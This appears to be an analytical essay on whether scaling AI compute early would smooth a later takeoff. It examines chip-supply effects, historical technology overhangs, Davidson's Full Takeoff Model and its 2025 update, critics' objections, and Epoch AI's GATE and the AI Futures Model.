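Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed and lists this as a limitation. But chipmakers build factories because they expect to sell chips. AI developers are some of their biggest customers, so rapid scaling increases chip sales and a halt would reduce them.

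How much a halt would reduce them depends on who else wants the chips. Games companies, scientists and ordinary businesses would still buy some. More importantly, a lab that stops research can keep serving customers with its existing models. This took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and takes 45% in Gan's model. If demand from research disappeared and demand from customers kept growing normally, chip growth might fall by about half, as in the middle case in the table. But customers might lose interest in models that had stopped improving, and chip growth would then fall further.

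Companies start building large data centres about two years ahead, so most of the chips due in the first year of an unexpected halt would already have data centres under construction to house them. Companies might cancel some orders, but many of the chips would still arrive. I'd guess that the most realistic of the three cases for a short, unexpected halt is that chips keep accumulating at nearly the usual rate. If the halt were long or widely expected, chip growth would have time to slow.

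The halt could also slow compute growth after it ends, because companies would have built fewer factories. Suppose compute stays flat during the 12-month halt and then doubles every 12 months instead of the usual six. In Gan's model, takeoff then lasts 22.5 months rather than 18 and ends 16.5 months later than it would have without the halt. In this case, scaling through that year would give up both the extra time and the smoother takeoff.

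If spending on early scaling funds factories that double the stock of chips by the start of takeoff, and labs use the same share of them for research, takeoff lasts 14.4 months instead of 18. The extra chips also make AI arrive earlier.

The earlier estimate was that doubling compute leaves the world with 0.13 OOM fewer chips when takeoff begins, assuming the extra purchases add nothing to the world's stock. If a developer that owns a tenth of the world's AI chips doubles its holdings, and all the extra chips are newly made, the stock rises by 10%, or 0.04 OOM, which cancels about a third of the reduction. But rivals tend to respond. If the five leading developers, starting with a combined 38% to 51% of the stock, all doubled their holdings with newly made chips, the stock would rise by 0.14 to 0.18 OOM, slightly more than the reduction.

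An industry-wide rush to buy newly made chips probably does not limit the world's stock of hardware at the start of takeoff. It can still reduce the unused share, because the largest run would be bigger, but undiscovered algorithms would replace much of the overhang removed this way. If a quarter of the extra chips were new and the rest came from other buyers, the stock would rise by only about 0.05 orders of magnitude. Early scaling therefore removes the most overhang when chip supply is tight and developers have to take chips from other uses, and the least when their money leads to new factories.

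Davidson's observation that chip production is hard to scale up is therefore quite important, though its effect changes over time. In the first months after a spending increase, factories can't raise output much, so developers mostly compete for existing chips. Over several years factories can raise output, so anyone who scales now to smooth a takeoff in the 2030s should expect a larger stock of chips by then.

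### Overhangs in other technologies

Other technologies have also stopped for a while and started again, so we can check whether they then improved unusually quickly. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks through several hundred graphs of technological progress and finds no good example. A good example would show steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the old trend because an important input had kept improving during the pause.

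The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. During the war, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, before progress stopped again.

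This resembles Gan's case in which chips accumulate as usual. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a pause in building the cars had no effect on the engines. AI Impacts points out that AI is different, since it is one of the main uses of graphics chips and the only use of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A ban on AI progress should therefore slow down the chips as well.

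Other cases look similar on a graph but have different causes. Progress in fibre-optic cables stalled and then caught up with its old trend because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, while earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists reached the limits of one design and then invented another. Neither is much evidence about the effects of a policy that stops AI research while chips keep improving.

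For Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, the author couldn't find comparable data on production costs before and after. People drank less after the ban than before it, which at least doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Nuclear power costs fell during the 1960s, then rose dramatically as safety rules became stricter. People who want looser rules hope prices will return to 1960s levels, about a tenth of today's, but they don't expect prices to fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

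AI Impacts suggests two more reasons why overhangs are rare. First, governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. For example, after scientists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, they replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the pause. Second, a ban drives away investors and researchers, who may be slow to return. AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed after a pause than at a faster one.

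I think this is fairly good evidence about what happens when governments end restrictions, but much weaker evidence about what a determined developer could do with a large stock of unused chips. In an earlier post, AI Impacts doubted that any great historical analogue existed, because it would have to involve a quantity that, like training compute, rose steadily until an outside event stopped it. AI Impacts also noted that if a limit on training compute is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang doesn't matter, since developers never get to use it.

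A reader of AI Impacts suggested that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so pausing that research creates no overhang. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause in frontier development. This is a reasonable explanation for why the historical search found so little, although it again assumes that chips would improve at the same rate if chipmakers lost their biggest customers.

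In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. The treaty limited the building of warships between the world wars, while aircraft kept improving. By the commenter's count, the American carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, from the equivalent of 7.3 large carriers to 61.2.

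The study examined data on the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for any other great power. A naval history blogger then convinced its author not to trust the figures, because they mixed warships with support vessels and at some points seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The blogger also argued that the United States would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan. Without a way to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the war, we can't use the carriers to estimate how much of the growth came from having waited.

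The commenter who proposed the treaty also argued, I think correctly, that an overhang doesn't require progress to catch up completely. A pause can leave a technology permanently behind and still make the first years afterwards unusually fast. Gan's halted lab finishes 5.2 months late and never returns to its original path, yet it is moving 35% faster at the end. A search for technologies that returned to their old trend could easily miss a case like that, especially with only one data point per year.

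Another commenter thought the history of deep learning was better evidence than jets or warships, because researchers have often beaten the best existing results soon after a hardware upgrade, just by trying algorithms that the old hardware couldn't run. That suggests new chips can lead to fast gains in AI. But researchers were working throughout, so this history isn't evidence of how quickly a field recovers after stopping for a year.

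## Testing both effects in the Full Takeoff Model

Gan's equations start at the beginning of takeoff and take the growth of compute as given, so they can't show how a change in spending today would move the start date. The Full Takeoff Model can in principle. Davidson designed it in 2023 as an extension of Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when training runs would be large enough for advanced AI. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a public website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model. Each run gives the date of AGI, the years from 20% to 100% automation, and the growth of effective compute along the way. Comparing two runs with different spending therefore gives both a timeline cost and a smoothing benefit.

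### One step of the simulation

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the core of the model is three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each one turns capital, labour and effective compute into output, and the share of tasks that AI does depends on how capable it is. The output determines how much capital, compute and automation the world has at the next step, and the calculation repeats.

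Each step starts with the largest training run, using the earlier formula for effective compute with spending split into two factors:

effective compute = world spending on compute × share of the world's compute in the run × FLOP per dollar × software

"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency. Davidson sets the growth of the first two inputs largely by hand. They grow at one pace until "wake-up", when investors and governments realise that AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year, and faster afterwards. He puts wake-up at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, world spending on compute doubles about every three years, and the largest run's share of it rises quickly to a cap of roughly 10%. He says this share triples every year as it rises, but the growth rate he gives, 72% compounded continuously, only doubles it, and his totals also imply a doubling.

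The other two inputs come from research, with diminishing returns:

FLOP per dollar ∝ (all hardware research spending to date)^5

software ∝ (all software research spending to date)^1.25

So each doubling of cumulative spending produces five doublings of FLOP per dollar, but only 1.25 doublings of software. The returns diminish because each further doubling takes as much money as everything spent before it. A field that has spent $100 billion and spends $10 billion a year adds 10% to its total this year, but only 5% ten years from now. Progress slows unless the annual budget keeps growing.

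Because the model uses cumulative spending, new money also takes time to have an effect. After wake-up, annual spending on hardware research grows by 17% a year instead of about 5%, but the cumulative total takes around eight years to grow faster than 10% a year. Extra money for chip research therefore has little effect on a takeoff that begins soon. Software responds faster because its research spending is already growing by 25% a year, enough to double software about every 2.2 years before any help from AI.

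Next, the model converts effective compute into automation. Davidson's central guess in 2023 was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would take 10,000 times less. The code uses these two numbers to set the compute needed for other levels of automation.

| Cognitive tasks AI can perform | Effective compute in the largest run (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) |
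|---|---|
| 6% (wake-up) | 5 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% (takeoff starts) | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 |
| 100% (takeoff ends) | 10^36 |

Automation then feeds back into research. Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. People can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour. If AI keeps up on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. Running far more AI raises output further, but only up to a point, because the human tasks become a bottleneck. With Davidson's central guess about how severe that bottleneck is, the range is:

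1/(1 − x) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1 − x)^3

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 1.95, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The same formula applies to the amount of research done in a year, although faster research reaches diminishing returns sooner. For software research, the full model adds another bottleneck, the compute needed for experiments.

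Investment gets a smaller boost. Spending on training grows with the world economy, so if AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run also grows four percentage points faster. More compute and better algorithms then allow a larger training run, which automates more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

### What the model gave in 2023

Davidson built up his estimate in stages, which shows how much each mechanism contributes. If only human investment mattered, effective compute would at first grow by about 0.7 OOM a year, then by 0.4 OOM once the largest run's share of the world's compute stopped rising. At those rates, crossing a gap of 4 OOM would take about eight years. In the simulation, which includes more delays, the crossing takes about 12 years without AI automation and about five with it.

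He then ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs, and the median takeoff fell to about three years. One reason is that he rejected combinations of inputs in which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy. Those combinations tended to have large gaps, so rejecting them lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOM. He repeated the exercise for people who think AGI is easier to build.

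| | Median requirement of about 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

These results depend on the version. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years for what is supposed to be the same analysis.

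Davidson's own probabilities also allowed for sudden jumps in capability, which the model excludes, and for practical delays. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gave about a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years, and 80% for under ten years. Assuming a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, he raised the one-year figure to 40% and the three-year figure to 70%. He warned that none of these numbers was robust.

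The peak growth rate is harder to find in the published results, but the doubling times of hardware and software give a rough idea. Five years before full automation, the median doubling times are 2.7 years for FLOP per dollar and 2.4 years for software, for a combined growth rate of 0.24 OOM a year. The combined rate rises to 0.5 OOM a year two years before full automation and 2.5 OOM a year one year before. These sums are approximate because the two medians may come from different runs, but most of the acceleration clearly happens very late. A takeoff could therefore become a year longer at the slow end without growth being any slower in its last year.

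### How to run the test

We can test early scaling by recording the three outputs of the central case, then changing only the growth of spending on compute and keeping AGI difficulty, the FLOP gap and the research budgets fixed. Changes to spending before and after wake-up need separate runs, because they have different effects.

Faster spending before wake-up gets AI to 6% automation sooner, so wake-up and the surge of investment that follows also come sooner. The timeline cost includes both the earlier automation and the earlier surge. Faster spending after wake-up mainly shortens takeoff by helping developers cross the gap more quickly.

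Neither run really tests Altman's argument, which depends on developers having less room to grow later. Testing it requires another run in which spending grows faster at first and more slowly afterwards, ending near the same level as in the central case.

There seem to be few published results of this kind. Davidson varied each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one, with the others fixed, and listed the seven that mattered most for takeoff speed. AGI difficulty and the FLOP gap came first, and the growth of spending isn't on the list. Riché has also run the model, to study software overhang. A 2025 update of the model changed several inputs to match newer data, and its appendix includes one relevant run. Raising the annual growth of world spending on chips after wake-up from 19% to 40% made takeoff happen about four months faster. It's unclear from the wording whether takeoff came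 earlier or became shorter. Either way, four months is very little in a model whose takeoffs mostly last between one and twelve years.

The 10,000 random runs can't isolate the effects of spending. Davidson correlated the growth rates of investment in different areas, and he made investment tend to grow faster when AGI was easier to develop. If the runs with high spending had shorter takeoffs, easier AGI might be the reason.

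Slides by Davidson, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, allow a quick check on how large the smoothing benefit could be. They divide the growth of effective compute as follows:

| Growth in OOM a year | Decade before 2023 | During takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

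Davidson's median gap in the slides is 3.5 OOM, which takes 2.7 years to cross at 1.3 OOM a year. If early scaling used up all the room for more spending, spending wouldn't grow during takeoff. Takeoff would then last 3.5 years, assuming the other two rates stayed the same. On these figures, using up the room for spending growth could therefore lengthen takeoff by at most about ten months.

### A version small enough to do by hand

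The slides use one average speed, so they give no peak. A slightly better version divides the 4 OOM gap into four steps of 1 OOM and lets AI speed up research more at each step. The lower formula is 1/(1 − x), where x is the level of automation halfway through each step. It gives research speeds of about 1.4, 1.9, 3 and 9 times the speed with people alone.

Suppose takeoff starts when effective compute has grown by another 2.4 OOM. Spending adds 0.6 OOM a year. Hardware and algorithms together add another 0.6, multiplied by the speedup once takeoff begins. These rates are close to those in the earlier breakdown based on Epoch AI's figures. In the baseline, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year, so takeoff starts after 24 months. During the first step of takeoff, it grows by 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.44 OOM a year, so the step takes 8.3 months. During the last step, it grows by 6 OOM a year,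 so the step takes two months.

| | Baseline | Faster before takeoff | Faster throughout | Faster before, slower during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth before takeoff (OOM a year) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spending growth during takeoff (OOM a year) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takeoff starts (months from now) | 24.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| AGI arrives (months from now) | 46.2 | 41.4 | 38.3 | 44.2 |
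| Length of takeoff (months) | 22.2 | 22.2 | 19.1 | 25.0 |
| Peak growth rate (OOM a year) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |

If developers spend faster only before takeoff, AGI arrives about five months sooner and the length of takeoff doesn't change. If they keep up the faster pace, AGI arrives eight months sooner and takeoff is three months shorter, so there is no smoothing benefit. Only the last column fits Altman's argument. There, spending has grown about 200-fold by the time AGI arrives, almost the same as in the baseline, but more of that growth comes early. AGI arrives two months sooner and takeoff lasts nearly three months longer.

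That trade looks less reasonable when we compare the peak growth rates. The peak falls by only 3%, because automated research contributes 5.4 of the baseline's final 6 OOM a year and spending contributes 0.6. Even if developers stopped increasing their spending in the last step, growth would still be very fast at the end.

The hand version has no wake-up and no diminishing returns, and progress in algorithms doesn't depend on how much compute researchers have for experiments. If it did, a slowdown in spending during takeoff would also slow progress in algorithms, and early scaling might smooth the peak more than it does in the table. The hand version is mainly useful for checking the direction of the full model's results. Someone who finds in the simulation that faster spending lengthens takeoff should look for the input that makes later spending grow more slowly.

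### Two years of takeoff for three years of waiting

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson found that when he kept the difficulty of AGI constant, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years. This doesn't show that the world would gain two years of takeoff for every three years it loses before AGI, so the result isn't a published estimate of the trade-off in Altman's claim.

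But Davidson got this result by changing the FLOP gap. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 FLOP in two worlds. In the first, the gap is 4 OOM, so AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and has a long time to speed up research before AGI. In the second, the gap is 2 OOM, so AI can't do 20% of tasks until 10^34 FLOP. Researchers in the second world have to get 2 OOM further without much help from AI, so AGI comes later. Only 2 OOM then remain, so takeoff is short. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the same reason, that earlier systems do less to accelerate AI development in a faster takeoff.

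The start of takeoff moves more than its end. If AGI comes three years later and takeoff is two years shorter, AI must reach 20% automation five years later. Wake-up also moves, because the code uses the same gap to calculate the requirements for low levels of automation. It comes at about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with a gap of 4 OOM and about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with a gap of 2 OOM. With the smaller gap, investors start spending heavily much later, which delays AGI further.

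The gap depends on which tasks are hard for AI, and a developer can't widen it by buying chips. The exchange rate is useful to a forecaster who learns more about the gap. For example, if AI turned out to be commercially useful long before it could replace people completely, the forecaster should expect both an earlier AGI and a longer takeoff. But a developer choosing a budget needs to know what happens when spending changes and the gap stays fixed.

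In the hand version, reducing the gap from 4 OOM to 2, with AGI equally hard, makes takeoff 11 months shorter and AGI nine months later, the same pattern that Davidson found. But spending faster throughout makes takeoff three months shorter and AGI eight months earlier. Applying the exchange rate to that spending plan would therefore give the wrong sign for the smoothing benefit.

When we compare worlds, earlier AGI comes with a slower takeoff if the worlds differ in the gap, but with a faster one if they differ in how hard AGI is to reach. In the 2023 results above, lowering the median requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP brings full automation forward by nearly ten years and shortens takeoff by about 14 months. We can't infer the effect of spending from either pattern.

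A critic of the model also objected that the exchange rate changes the gap while every other input stays fixed. Whatever made the gap wide might change other inputs too. If takeoff were slow because some tasks were very hard to automate, those tasks would probably also slow research. The critic widened the gap from 4 OOM to 7, made unautomated tasks a more severe bottleneck in research, and removed the option of making up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later, even though AGI was as hard to train as before.

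### The 2025 update

By early 2025, the model's inputs were badly out of date. In the original version, effective compute for the largest run grew about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI's newer figures were 4–5× for physical compute and 3× for algorithms, or about 12× in total. The 2025 update adopted these figures. Because the model calculates software progress from research spending, the update reached 3× a year for algorithms by raising the growth of research inputs to 2.4× a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

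The second change was more speculative. The author estimated that the best systems of late 2024 used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate roughly 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's central case, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about 6 OOM of effective compute. Extrapolating from 2.5%, the author concluded that full automation would need only about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, several thousand times less than Davidson had assumed.

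| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original inputs | about 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The original date is 2040, rather than the 2044 of Davidson's central case, probably because the website's version allows AI to make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. Davidson found that allowing this brought AGI forward by about five years. The update's headline date of 2030 averages several scenarios, including an aggressive one that reached full automation in 2026 and a conservative one that reached it in 2035.

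The faster growth also reduces the time that extra compute saves. By the hand rule, a doubling of compute saves about nine months when effective compute grows 2.5× a year, but only 3.3 months when it grows 12× a year. The 2023 inputs would therefore give a timeline cost almost three times too high. They would also give a longer time to cross the gap, since 4 OOM takes ten years at a constant 2.5× a year but less than four at 12×.

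The update made dated forecasts, so we can check some of them. In its central scenario, AI could automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% or more by the end of 2026. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, rated Claude as leading under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. On that measure, the forecast was too high for 2025 and about right for 2026. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading work under human supervision is different from being able to automate it. The update's starting figure of 2.5% was also an educated guess, so the apparent match in 2026 tells us little about the curve between 2.5% and 20%.

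The author expected revenue at the leading AI companies to grow 3–10× during 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to over $20 billion (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*), which is near the bottom of that range. For 2026, the author expected a surge of investment, more public concern, and mass layoffs directly attributed to AI in some industries. The investment clearly came, but the evidence on jobs is weaker. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations 19% below that of their peers. This is a large effect on one group, but not the mass layoffs the author expected.

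The aggressive scenario now looks wrong. In it, AI fully automates all tasks by the end of 2026. By around the end of 2025, it either clearly beats human researchers on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, or solves nearly all the problems in those tiers. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI declared the harder fourth tier saturated that month. Progress on mathematics was therefore not far behind even this scenario, but the automation of whole jobs was far behind it. This combination is hard to fit into a model that puts all of AI's abilities on one scale.

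The update's most interesting error may be about the speed of research. In its central scenario, AI barely speeds up progress in 2026 and 2027, and the acceleration starts in 2028, when AI automates more than 80% of research. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that scenario. Davidson's equations can accommodate the estimate, since the automation formula allows up to a 1.95-fold increase when AI does 20% of the tasks. But if AI explains even part of the acceleration at Anthropic, the feedback from automation has started earlier than the update projected.

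Training costs also differed from the scenario, in which developers trained the best models of 2027 in data centres costing around $10 billion. A reader pointed out that data centres would cost more than this. The author agreed, but noted that a single training run might use only a small part of a company's compute budget. The model has no good way to handle this difference, because it tracks spending on the largest run, whereas the policy question is usually about total spending.

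### What critics think is wrong with it

The FLOP gap has more influence on takeoff speed than anything except AGI difficulty, but there is little evidence about its size. Davidson combined several clues: brain size and intelligence in animals and humans suggested a gap of about 2 OOM, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested about 5, and the possibility that some tasks need much longer training suggested more than 5. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that several of these clues measure the wrong thing. The compute needed to take AI from beginner to champion at Go reflects the range of skill within one game, whereas the gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid work is for AI than the easiest, across very different kinds of work.

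The reviewer also thought that some of the clues were lower bounds and that Davidson shouldn't have averaged them. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOM and another shows that it is at least 4, it makes sense to conclude that it is at least 4. This points to a longer takeoff within the model. But the reviewer expected a faster takeoff overall, because some new technique could improve AI suddenly in a way the model can't represent. Davidson did allow for this outside the model by assigning about a 6% chance to a large jump in capability around the human level.

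The automation curve causes another problem, noticed by the critic who questioned the exchange rate. If AGI becomes harder while the requirement for 20% automation stays the same, the code makes the earliest tasks easier to automate. Raising the AGI requirement to 10^39 FLOP and the gap to 7 OOM brings wake-up forward by about two and a half years, though the easy tasks haven't changed. Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, we should expect them to be more bunched together below it too. That seems a fair default, but it affects any test of early spending, because the result depends heavily on when wake-up happens. In one of the critic's examples, AGI arrives a little over a year earlier with the original curve and 3.4 years earlier with a version that leaves the early tasks unchanged.

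The model may also underestimate the benefit of extra compute. It multiplies compute by software, so a better algorithm gives the same multiplier at every scale. The reviewer cited experiments in which increasing a transformer's compute tenfold helped as much as increasing an LSTM's about 15-fold. If that pattern continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the model would underestimate the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 150. Extra spending would then bring AGI forward by more than the model estimates.

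Delays would push the other way, but the simulation lets AI start work as soon as developers have built it. The reviewer pointed out that progress can accelerate without limit only if the delay between building a better AI and using it shrinks towards zero. If the delay never falls below a few months, growth has to level off. Davidson expects delays within AI research to be short, because there are fewer regulations and no customers to persuade, and he lengthened his own takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for them. The code also appears to update the largest training run continuously as software improves, whereas real developers may train a model for months before they can use it. Of the three outputs, this distorts the peak growth rate most, because that rate comes from the part of the simulation where everything happens within a few months.

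The reviewer compared the project to someone in 1750 forecasting the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still considered the model close to the best this kind of analysis can do. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer also suggested varying each input under many settings of the others, and varying inputs in pairs, because an input that hardly matters in the central case might matter a lot in other cases. Epoch AI itself calls what it published a "superficial sensitivity analysis". For early scaling, the obvious pair to vary is spending growth and the FLOP gap, because extra chips can cover most of a gap of 1 OOM but very little of a gap of 8.

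The most serious limitation for this question, which Davidson admits, is that the model doesn't include companies' reasons for investing. It uses what he calls "hacky assumptions" about how fast spending grows before and after wake-up, and apart from the small boost from economic growth, nothing in the simulation changes those rates. In reality, a developer that doubles its spending early may attract more investors, alarm its rivals or run out of money, and each of these would change how fast spending grows during takeoff. In the hand version, that later growth rate determines whether early scaling shortens or lengthens takeoff by three months, but whoever runs the test has to enter it as an input.

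## What later takeoff models say about the same trade

Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates how fast spending grows instead of having the user enter it. An imaginary decision-maker called a social planner divides the world's output among consumption, AI chips, hardware research, algorithm research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also splits the chips between training AI and running it. It considers the whole future and picks the plan that gives a representative household the most satisfaction from consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

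The link from compute to automation resembles Davidson's. AI starts to take over more tasks once the largest training run passes a threshold, and each further OOM of effective compute automates an equal share of the remaining tasks. With a gap of 4 OOM, each one adds a quarter. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on this sum:

growth of effective compute = growth of algorithmic efficiency + (new chips ÷ existing chips) − depreciation

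Depreciation is about 30% a year, because chips fail or become obsolete.

In *GATE*, AI has a weaker effect on research than in Davidson's model, where AI does research tasks itself. Hardware and algorithms in *GATE* improve with spending on research, so AI helps mainly by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that this all but rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because the world economy would have to grow by more than 1,000% in a year for algorithms to improve by several orders of magnitude that year.

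Chips also cost more when the planner buys them in a hurry. *GATE* multiplies their normal price by:

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here g is the number of new chips a year relative to the existing stock, a sets how soon supply bottlenecks matter, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. The paper considers values of χ above 2. If a is one year and χ is 3, a planner who buys as many chips in a year as already exist pays 2.3 times the normal price for each. One who buys three times as many as exist pays seven times the normal price, so tripling the order makes the bill nine times as large. A planner who expects to need many chips therefore has reason to start buying early, even apart from safety.

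### What "extra" spending means when a planner chooses it

In Davidson's model, a user can raise spending growth without changing anything else. *GATE* has no equivalent input, because its planner chooses the level of spending it considers best. To get more compute, the user has to change something that affects the planner's choice. For example, a more patient planner invests more, and a tax on chips makes it invest less. The software also lets the user cap large training runs.

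Each of these changes affects spending later as well as now. A more patient planner buys more chips both before and during takeoff, so comparing it with an impatient one can't isolate the effect of buying early. The closest thing to a clean test would be to compare outcomes with and without a tax on chips that ends when takeoff begins. The difference would show the effect of earlier spending, including how the planner changes its later purchases in response.

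We also need to decide whether "extra" means more than the planner would spend or more than the world actually spends, because the two amounts differ greatly. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 60 times the large cloud companies' capital spending that year. The figure is high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and in the model, bringing forward the date when AI can do all their work is worth an enormous amount.

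Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more cautious. They assumed that AI developers capture only a small part of the benefits of their research, but this barely changed investment in 2025. When they also gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output. They don't know why this is still far above actual investment. They also think the model's default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely.

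### Does early investment leave less room for a later surge?

The planner does roughly what Altman recommends. The launch post for *GATE* describes investment in compute of more than 10% of world GDP as about 50 times the level of early 2025, which implies that actual investment was about 0.2%. A world that already spends 24% of its output on AI can raise that share by at most a factor of four, or 0.6 OOM, while one that enters takeoff at 0.2% could in principle raise it by 2.7 OOM. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same spending, but the gap between them is too large for that to change the comparison.

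Real investors are more likely to hold back at first, which makes a later surge in spending possible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that they will invest, release a product and see how much it earns before deciding whether to spend more. The uncertain version of *GATE* should produce something similar. Until AI has automated 30% of tasks, the planner can't tell whether automation will stall there. Once AI passes that point, that uncertainty is gone and the planner makes a new plan, presumably with much more investment. This is a derivation from the equations, but it suggests that caution before takeoff can cause a jump in spending during it.

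We can also derive the effect of having twice as many chips when takeoff begins. Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year, the price rule has the values above, and the baseline has 10 units of chips and buys 20 more a year.

| | Existing chips | New chips a year | Growth of effective compute (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 1.22 |
| Twice the stock, same number of new chips | 20 | 20 | 0.78 |
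| Twice the stock, same spending on new chips | 20 | 28 | 0.96 |
| Twice the stock, twice the spending | 20 | 40 | 1.22 |

Doubling the stock brings the start of takeoff forward by about three months at the baseline growth rate. Takeoff is then slower unless spending on new chips also doubles. If spending stays the same, growth is about a fifth lower. This is despite the money buying 28 units instead of 20, since a larger industry can fill the order with less strain.

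When the planner already has more chips, it might buy either more or fewer new ones, because it needs them less urgently but can also get them more cheaply. Only running the model would show which effect is stronger, and neither the launch post nor Potlogea and Ho report how a tax or a cap changes the date or length of automation.

Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the *GATE* software sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply. A smoothing benefit of two or three months could easily be smaller than the error from a failed search. *GATE* also has no competing companies, so it doesn't model a developer that spends more because a rival did.

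### Coding, research judgement and experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a later takeoff. The takeoff begins with an automated coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI, and ends with superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons to a guess at the horizon needed to fully automate coding. The horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows more slowly if compute growth slows, and faster if AI is already helping with research. By default, each doubling of the horizon is also easier than the last.

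After that, the model adds what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions, select experiments and learn from the results. Research taste matters because even a company with unlimited programmers has a limited number of chips for running experiments, and a researcher with better judgement gets more out of each experiment.

Whether takeoff speeds up by itself depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the model, b is the length of each doubling of research speed divided by the length of the one before, when taste is the only thing improving. In the median case b is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, so the doublings get faster.

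Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If b is 1.2, five doublings take 22 months. If b is 0.7, five take just over eight months, and even an unlimited number would take only ten months. So when b is low, takeoff can be very fast on the chips the company already has. When b is above 1, the company needs a growing supply of compute to keep up the pace, and some simulated takeoffs stall until more chips arrive.

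### When compute stops growing

One of the model's developers ran an unreleased version of it with compute for both training and experiments held flat from a certain date on, and posted the results in an online discussion. The other settings are those preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors.

| | Compute keeps growing | Growth stops at the start of 2029 | Growth stops at the start of 2027 |
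|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2030 | March 2031 | 2039 |
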